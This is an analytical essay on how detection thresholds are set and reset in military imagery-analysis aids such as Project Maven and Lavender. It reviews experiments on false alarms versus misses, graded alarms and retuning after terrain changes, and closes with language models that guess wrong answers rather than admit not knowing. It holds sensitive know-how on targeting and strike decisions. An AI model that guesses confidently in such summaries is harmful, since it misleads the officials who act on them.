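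These results depend on misses being the worse error. Before a strike, false alarms may be worse, and the commander may want an analyst to demand strong evidence even when the aid has flagged a target.

Practice with feedback may help. In Schuler's experiments (*Navigating Imperfect Automation*, 2024), people tracked a moving object while an imperfect aid scanned for threats. They came closer to the calculated best strategy over time, and those who knew how likely the aid was to be right adjusted slightly faster. Imagery analysts get much less feedback, particularly about images they passed over.

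Even an analyst who makes the full adjustment overturns few of the aid's verdicts, about 840 of the 10,000 images in the example. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) developed a measure of how much a person contributes to the outcome of such a system and applied it to autonomous weapons. They conclude that the contribution is often low even when the person has major functions, so keeping a human "in the loop" does not ensure meaningful control. Agreement alone doesn't prove that an analyst has no influence, because the analyst may have reached the same conclusion independently. But an agency that relies on human approval as a safeguard should check how often the analyst stops a false detection.

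### When users set the threshold themselves

Another option is to let users choose the aid's threshold. They know the task and can change the setting when the situation changes. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010), in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, tested how well people do this.

In the first experiment, 72 engineering students ran a simulated factory. A red or green light indicated whether each product was faulty, and the students had no other evidence. They set the light's threshold and could change it after every ten products. The researchers told them the share of faulty products, either 15 or 85 percent, and the penalty for each type of error. In some batches the penalty was 120 points for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, and in others these were reversed.

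When the costs were reversed, the students should have changed β almost sixfold, but on average they changed it by a factor of about 1.6. They responded better to the share of faulty products, and those whose screen displayed the PPV and NPV for each threshold they considered adjusted to it almost perfectly. Students who saw these values still adjusted far too little to the costs. They lost an average of 8.7 points per product, compared with 11.8 for students who did not see them. A second experiment with 57 students gave similar results.

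Many participants said they aimed for about 95 percent on one measure and about 85 percent on the other, such as a PPV of 95 percent and an NPV of 85 percent. That worked acceptably in the factory, where faults were common or very common, but it would work very badly in a search for rare targets. With launchers in 1 percent of images, the NPV is 99 percent even if the aid never flags anything, so a user with this habit would concentrate on raising the PPV. At a PPV of 85 percent, the example aid would flag only about 3 of the 100 launchers.

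Botzer and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Lehto and colleagues, in which people who set their own threshold did almost as well as those with an automatically optimised one, even though about 30 percent of their adjustments went in the wrong direction. Small threshold errors often have little effect on performance, so good results don't prove that users know whether to raise or lower the threshold. Users can still give the software the information it needs to calculate the setting, such as news that an attack has become more likely.

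### Graded alarms

An aid can also leave the trade-off to the analyst by giving more than two answers. A graded or likelihood alarm shows how strong the evidence is, either in grades such as "danger", "warning" and "safe" or as a probability. The analyst then needs a different cutoff for each grade, found by dividing β by the likelihood ratio of the aid's score, which might be 20 for one grade and 2 for another.

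A yes-or-no verdict discards this difference. In the launcher example, if the pair's errors are independent, their best possible d′ is about 2.3 with a yes-or-no verdict and 2.5 with the full score. At d′ 2.5, the total cost would be about 2,100 instead of 2,550. People get that benefit only if they use the score well, and the experiments have had mixed results on whether they do.

In *Differential Effects of Likelihood Alarm Technology and False-Alarm vs. Miss Prone Automation*, Clark, Peyton and Bustamante (2009) had 100 university students fly a simulated drone and decide when to release a weapon. An aid advised them on that decision through either a two-level or a three-level alarm. The students made the most accurate decisions when the aid used the three-level alarm and was prone to false alarms.

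Swanson (2010), in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, reports that Clark and colleagues found no such benefit with a miss-prone aid and attributes this to users relying less on that aid. The design of the alarm could also explain it. A false-alarm-prone aid gives many alarms of mixed quality, and grading them helps users tell good alarms from bad. But a miss-prone aid's main errors are misses, which all appeared at the alarm's lowest level, the word "OK" in a green box, so grading the alarms couldn't reveal them.

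An aid's stated confidence can also shift people's cutoffs for reporting a target without them using that confidence well. Spain (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, showed students simulated radar images for one second each and asked whether an enemy target was present. The aid stated a confidence of 25, 50 or 75 percent, which matched the share of images that contained a target. As confidence rose from 25 to 75 percent, people's false alarm rate rose from 36 to 63 percent. The false alarm rate was also higher when Spain described the system as an expert (51 percent) than when the description made it sound like a novice (45 percent), although both versions performed identically.

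Spain found that aided participants were no more sensitive than unaided ones, with an average d′ of 0.29 against 0.31. This comparison probably understates the aid's value, because the analysis calculated d′ separately for each confidence level. Within a level, the aid gives every image the same rating, so it can't help anyone tell the images apart. The benefit should appear when all the levels are combined, but even then it was modest. The reported rates imply that people were right on about 60 percent of the images that came with a rating. Someone who ignored the pictures, reported a target at 75 percent confidence, reported none at 25 percent and guessed at 50 percent would have been right on 67 percent.

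Spain's standard for good use of the aid was also too low. Under that standard, the ideal was to report a target on 75 percent of the images that the aid rated 75 percent likely to contain one. But a false alarm and a miss each lost one point, so a person who couldn't make anything out in those images should have reported a target on all of them.

More precise information from the aid doesn't always help. In two of their three experiments, Bartlett and McCarley added a number for the strength of the evidence to each verdict, such as "Orange 2.14". Adding the number produced no detectable gain over the verdict alone. Participants knew that higher numbers meant stronger evidence, but nobody told them how much stronger, so they may not have known how to use the numbers. Wickens and Colcombe also found no benefit from a three-level collision alert over a two-level one.

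*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) compared alarm types in simulated subway security checks. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, and 30 percent of the images contained a forbidden item. At 80 percent reliability, the aid would give the following messages per 100 images, on average.

| Message | Images with a forbidden item | Images without one | Share with an item |
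|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 17 | 5 | 77% |
| Warning | 7 | 9 | 44% |
| Possible safe | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| Safe | 2 | 40 | 5% |

A two-level alarm would combine the top two rows into "danger", which would be right 63 percent of the time, and the bottom two into "safe". With the 90 percent reliable aid, people did worse with the four-level alarm than with the two-level alarm. Their average d′ with the four-level alarm was 1.87, well below the aid's own 2.56, while people with the two-level alarm did slightly better than the aid. At the lower reliabilities, people's performance did not differ significantly between the two alarm types.

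Zhou recommends graded alarms for less reliable aids and two-level alarms for more reliable ones. The evidence is weak, because the experiment had only 18 valid datasets, six for each level of reliability. The case for graded alarms at 70 percent reliability rests mainly on participants' stated preferences. Zhou also reports that people with the two-level alarm outperformed the 70 percent reliable aid by about 70 percent, which implies a d′ of about 1.8. But Zhou estimates that most participants had a d′ of roughly 2 without an aid, although the experiment didn't test this. If that estimate is right, the 70 percent reliable aid may have made them worse.

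Zhou's participants also tried flagged-only review, which hid the images the aid judged safe. Those with the 70 percent reliable aid were reluctant to trust it, since it would hide 9 of every 30 forbidden items. Those with the 90 percent reliable aid rated this mode highest, although it would still hide 3 in 30. Zhou did not compare detection performance in this mode with performance in the others, so the ratings don't show whether it was a good choice.

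Some of the disagreement between experiments may come from where designers put the boundaries between grades. Swanson tested aids that gave one of three outputs, "yes", "no" or "uncertain", all with a d′ of 2. Widening the uncertain band raised the accuracy of the "yes" and "no" outputs from 90 to 96 percent, but left the user without advice more often. All the aids improved detection. The graded ones seemed to help slightly more than a yes-or-no aid that was 84 percent reliable, but the difference could have been due to chance.

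How often a label such as "danger" is correct also depends on the base rate. If only 1 percent of the images in Zhou's experiment had contained a forbidden item, "danger" messages from the 80 percent reliable aid would have been right about 7 percent of the time instead of 77 percent. An analyst searching for rare launchers would be better served by a screen that showed the 7 percent probability than by one that showed the word "danger".

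## Setting and resetting thresholds in imagery systems

The cost-minimising rule depends on a detector searching the same kind of images for which its threshold was set. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known programme for detecting objects in drone video and satellite images, shows how far performance can fall when the images change. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and the author of a 2026 book on the project, told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30 percent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was largely green. In Ukraine they couldn't recognise objects in snow, and detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 percent.

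### What Maven's accuracy figures measure

Maven's detections now go into the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines them with many other sources. Every US combatant command uses it. The NGA took operational control of Maven in January 2023, according to C4ISRNET's *Geospatial intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI* (2023). DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield* reports that the Pentagon has since made the Maven Smart System a programme of record, which gives it dedicated funding.

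Published reports usually give Maven's accuracy as a single number. In its first trial, in 2017, the software correctly identified people, cars and buildings about 60 percent of the time, and about 80 percent after little more than a week of updates, according to UAS Vision. In later tests with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, human analysts correctly identified objects 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent.

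None of these figures separates false alarms from misses. Suppose 100 tanks are in view. One detector flags 60 objects, all of them tanks, and another flags 150 objects, 90 of them tanks. Someone could call either detector 60 percent accurate, because the first finds 60 percent of the tanks and 60 percent of the second's flags are correct. But the first misses 40 tanks and gives no false alarms, while the second misses 10 tanks and gives 60 false alarms.

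More than half of Maven's detections during its early use in Somalia were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. That puts the PPV below 50 percent, but there is no matching figure for the people and vehicles that the software missed.

The analysts in Somalia soon stopped using the software. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that it was "picking up everything" and that its marks flickered because it judged each frame of video separately. If an object's score hovers around the threshold, its mark will appear in one frame and vanish in the next. Engineers can reduce this flicker by setting a high threshold to start marking an object and a lower one to keep marking it. The analysts tried again after someone from the project joined them and helped them adjust how they used the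 software. During a raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. This changed some sceptics' minds, although one detection isn't enough to tell how many other people the software missed.

Official statements are less specific. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving its models to "meet or exceed human" performance among Maven's contributions, but gives no error rates. Manson says the Maven team found this comparison hard to make because it had no baseline for human accuracy. Via Satellite (2023) reported that an NGA official expected the people who brief commanders and the president to call object identification "not good enough".

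Some of this secrecy is deliberate. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years and that its budget is classified. No public figures exist for its current hit rate, false alarm rate or thresholds, or for the base rates where it operates, so outsiders can't calculate the cost ratio its settings imply.

### Who chooses Maven's threshold

It isn't public who sets the threshold or whether users can change it. According to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, users can choose which algorithms to run on their data. Switching algorithms may change the balance between false alarms and misses, but users would need to know each algorithm's error rates to do this deliberately. Showing them confidence scores wouldn't be enough either. Pierson writes that there is "limited doctrine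 for handling confidence scores", so an analyst who sees a score of 0.6 has little official guidance on what to do with it.

Whether the threshold differs by task isn't public either, but military planners seem willing to accept different risks in different places. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes an argument that the US could tolerate more mistakes in a war at sea than in a city. If the US declared part of the sea a war zone and civilian ships had time to leave, most of the remaining vessels would be hostile. A higher base rate and a lower cost of false alarms both lower β, so the rule would give a more lenient threshold. But the argument depends on the civilians having left, and a fishing boat that never heard the warning would be in more danger under the more lenient threshold.

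Some evidence suggests that Israeli commanders set a threshold for Lavender, software that searches databases for suspected combatants. Citing a Washington Post article, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that its use reflected the confidence levels human commanders accepted. If so, the people responsible for the strikes also decided how strong the evidence had to be. Whether they chose well depends on what the scores meant and what checks followed.

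### Sonar images and West Point cadets

Few experiments with realistic military images vary the type of error. In one, 50 students in two groups searched sonar images for mines with advice from target recognition software and from a supposed human teammate. The software was wrong on about 31 percent of images for both groups. For one group, 25 percent of its verdicts were false alarms and 5.6 percent were misses, and for the other these figures were reversed. Trust in the software fell by similar amounts in both groups as the experiment went on.

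The type of error did affect other attitudes. Students with the miss-prone software trusted their teammate more, and only they became more confident in their own ability. They may have found mines that the software had missed and taken this as a sign of their own skill. But they received no feedback after training, so some of the objects they took for mines may have been rocks. The miss-prone software also missed a mine in 25 percent of the images, so at least a quarter of the images contained mines, which are much rarer in real searches.

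In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets then received advice that the researchers said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Half of the advice was wrong.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of the easier trials with advice, compared with 9.0 percent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had taken the same test in 2022. These percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates, adjusted for differences between the groups, were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The cadets may have done better because of their training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but they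 were also much better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77 percent of the practice trials right compared with 52 percent for the public. The adjustment took practice scores into account, but five practice trials are a rough measure of skill.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, which they interpret as a reluctance to use it. That figure probably includes trials in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the advice, so there was nothing to change. If so, it is weak evidence of distrust. The cadets had AI advice in 516 of the easier trials, and it should have been correct in about 258 of them. The researchers counted 229 rejections, which would mean that cadets rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations, and that seems unlikely.

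The experiment provides limited evidence about working analysts. The cadets were students earning a little course credit, and they examined one aircraft at a time instead of searching large images for rare targets. They always gave their own answer before seeing the advice, which probably made them less likely to follow it blindly. Kahn and colleagues point out that the design couldn't test whether people fail to act when a system gives no alert, and they don't compare wrong "hostile" advice with wrong "friendly" advice. The results therefore don't show whether a system for officers should be set to allow more false alarms or more misses.

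Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing in these conditions, and in 4.6 percent when they read that testing was still under way. Members of the public changed their answers at almost the same rate in both cases. If analysts respond the same way as the cadets, telling them that a detector hasn't been tested in snow might make them check its results more carefully.

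### What puts a threshold out of date

A threshold can become wrong even if nobody touches the software. The table shows how several changes affect the calculation.

| Change | What it alters | How the threshold should move |
|---|---|---|
| Targets become rarer | Base rate | Stricter |
| The agency has fewer reviewers | Number of flags that people can open | Stricter |
| Analysts start using detections to propose strikes | Cost of a false alarm | Stricter |
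| New terrain, weather or sensor | Scores of targets, background or both | Either way, depending on new tests |
| Better concealment | Scores of targets | More lenient if misses are costly enough, otherwise stricter |
| Decoys | Number of harmless objects with high scores | Usually stricter, but this may not help |

Losing analysts can call for a higher threshold even if the images stay the same. With three hours of review, the detector with a d′ of 2 should flag 180 of the 10,000 images, and analysts find 42 of the 100 launchers. If half the analysts leave and the threshold stays the same, the rest open half the flagged images at random and find 21 launchers. If the agency raises the threshold so that the software flags only 90 images, the remaining analysts can open them all and find about 30.

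More decisions, like fewer staff, leave reviewers less time for each one. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. The 18th Airborne Corps ran its targeting cell with about 20 people, who would each have 72 seconds per decision if they shared the work equally. Kraus recounts that one officer in Manson's book described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Accepting detections this quickly might be reasonable if they were nearly always right, but a threshold set on the assumption that reviewers will remove false alarms is too lenient if they no longer have time to do so.

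A new use can also change which detections count as errors. Pierson says an analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, whereas someone choosing targets may have to distinguish a T-72 from a T-90, two Russian models. A T-72 labelled as a T-90 is a hit in a count of tanks but a false alarm for an officer looking for T-90s. Similarly, Maven's algorithms in Ukraine couldn't distinguish a working tank from one whose turret had been blown off. That matters little for finding where a battle took place, but an army using the detections to choose targets could waste missiles on wrecks.

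Decoys can make a threshold useless for some decisions. Suppose an adversary puts out 100 decoys that look exactly like the 100 launchers. Even an image with a very high score then has at most a 50 percent chance of showing a real launcher. An analyst can still use the detector to decide where to point a camera. But if a strike on a decoy would do more harm than a missed launcher, perhaps because people live nearby, the rule requires a probability above 50 percent, which no image can reach on its score alone. The agency would need other evidence, such as heat from an engine.

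### Recalculating the threshold after snow

Suppose it snows where the detector with a d′ of 2 is searching. A miss is still as bad as 100 false alarms, and 100 of the 10,000 images still show a launcher. How much a new threshold helps depends on what the snow does to the scores.

A change in conditions might lower every score by one standard deviation, for example because the images have less contrast. The detector would then separate launchers from empty ground as well as before, but its threshold would be too high. Alternatively, snow might cover the launchers and lower only their scores, which would reduce d′ from 2 to 1.

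| | Launchers found | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the snow | 84 | 1,583 | 3,160 |
| All scores fall, old threshold | 50 | 228 | 5,210 |
| All scores fall, new threshold | 84 | 1,583 | 3,160 |
| Only launcher scores fall, old threshold | 50 | 1,583 | 6,560 |
| Only launcher scores fall, new threshold | 69 | 3,090 | 6,140 |

If all the scores fall by the same amount, lowering the threshold by that amount restores the detector's original performance. If only the launchers' scores fall, the best new threshold reduces the total cost by just 6 percent and almost doubles the number of flags. In that case, the agency needs a better detector, a sensor less affected by snow, or more evidence from other sources.

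A fall in the launchers' scores alone is more harmful than a fall in all scores, and harder to notice. When all scores fall, the number of flags drops from 1,667 to 278, which should prompt someone to investigate. When only the launchers' scores fall, it drops only to 1,633. Analysts would then find 50 launchers instead of 84 and could easily conclude that the adversary had moved some away.

In Ukraine, retraining was the right response, because the algorithms no longer recognised their targets. The Americans collected more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and asked companies such as Microsoft and Amazon to improve the algorithms overnight. Manson says that detection scores rose again, but that this took time. Retraining can also require a new threshold. Tanks are unusually common in pictures of a convoy and easy to see on a road,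 so a model trained on such pictures may give probabilities that are too high once the tanks disperse, and still miss tanks under trees.

### How often to retune

Ish and colleagues advise agencies to re-evaluate and retune their systems regularly. This means continuing to collect test data after a system enters service and checking whether people still use its output as planned and still have as much time to review it. If priorities have changed, the agency may need a different balance between false alarms and misses, or even a different measure of success.

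How often to reset a threshold depends on how fast conditions change. The 18th Airborne Corps worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback, according to Probasco. Soldiers also reported problems between deadlines. When they noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they worked with its developers to improve it. A fixed schedule works well for slow changes, but after a sudden change, such as the first snow, an agency shouldn't wait up to three months to reset the threshold.

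Detecting a large drop in performance doesn't take many images. Suppose an agency has 20 recent images that it knows contain launchers in snow. At its old hit rate of 84 percent, the detector would miss about 3 of them, and at 50 percent it would miss about 10. If the agency investigates whenever the detector misses at least 7, it will notice a drop of this size 94 percent of the time. If the hit rate hasn't changed, it will investigate needlessly about 3 percent of the time. Detecting a fall from 84 to 80 percent with reasonable confidence would take more than 500 such images, but a change that small does much less harm.

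Images whose contents are known are hard to obtain. An agency could photograph its own vehicles in the snow, but they may not look like the adversary's. It could also use images of sites that other sources have confirmed. Warren and colleagues warn that analysts may lose skills as they come to depend on AI, and they suggest building datasets to train them. The same images could therefore test both the detector and the analysts.

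Approval rules can make it harder to reset thresholds. Pierson complains that the usual process freezes a model at approval, and wants authorisation to include retraining, updates and monitoring from the start. The freeze guards against untested changes, since an update that works better in snow may do worse in the desert, and nobody will know until someone tests it. But changing a threshold doesn't change the model, so an agency could test the model at a range of thresholds before approving it and let units move within that range. The NGA could try this in the pilot programme it has launched to accredit computer vision models.

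### Language models that sort and summarise reports

Language models have added another source of errors to these systems. Manson says that in Maven they speed up the steps that lead to a decision rather than find targets in images. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the models allow the Maven Smart System to process about 5,000 targets a day instead of about 1,000, and that the ability to cross-check is eroding. If the number of people checking stayed the same, each target would receive a fifth as much attention.

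An agency that uses a language model to sort reports can set a threshold on the model's scores, as with images, if it has checked what the scores mean. When a model summarizes a report, it can invent a fact or leave out an important one. There may be no single threshold to adjust in this case, but the agency can still change how often each error occurs through its choice of model and the instructions it gives. A model told to include only what the report clearly supports will probably invent less and omit more.

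Which error is worse depends on who reads the summary. If an analyst uses it to decide whether to open the full report, an invented threat wastes a few minutes, because the analyst will discover the mistake on reading the original. An omitted threat may mean that nobody opens the report. But if the summary goes to an official who will never see the original, an invented threat could lead to a harmful decision. The model should therefore include doubtful details for the analyst and be much stricter for the official. Unlike a yes-or-no detector, it can also include a detail and state the doubt, for example by writing that a garbled recording may mention a shipment on Thursday.

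Models differ widely in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses its AA-Omniscience test to measure how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) gives rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

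A model with a high guessing rate can still be the better choice. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59 percent of the rest, while another answers 40 correctly and guesses wrong on 11 percent of the rest. The first gives about 18 wrong answers and the second about 7, but the first also gives 30 more correct ones. The first is better if a wrong answer is less than about 3.7 times as bad as no answer.

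These results apply only partly to intelligence reports. The test asks for general facts that a model must remember, whereas a model writing a summary has the text in front of it. A model that often guesses on the test might also guess missing details in a report, such as a date, but the test doesn't measure this. It is even less informative about omissions. Declining to answer a question is different from leaving an important sentence out of a summary, so a model with a rate of 4 percent could still omit a crucial detail.

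Readers will also catch inventions more easily than omissions. They can look for the passage that supports each statement, and the software can help by linking to it, but to find an omission they have to read the whole report, which the summary was supposed to spare them. An agency can measure both errors by asking analysts to list the important facts in a sample of reports before they see the summaries, then counting how many of those facts the summaries omit and how many statements in the summaries have no support in the reports.
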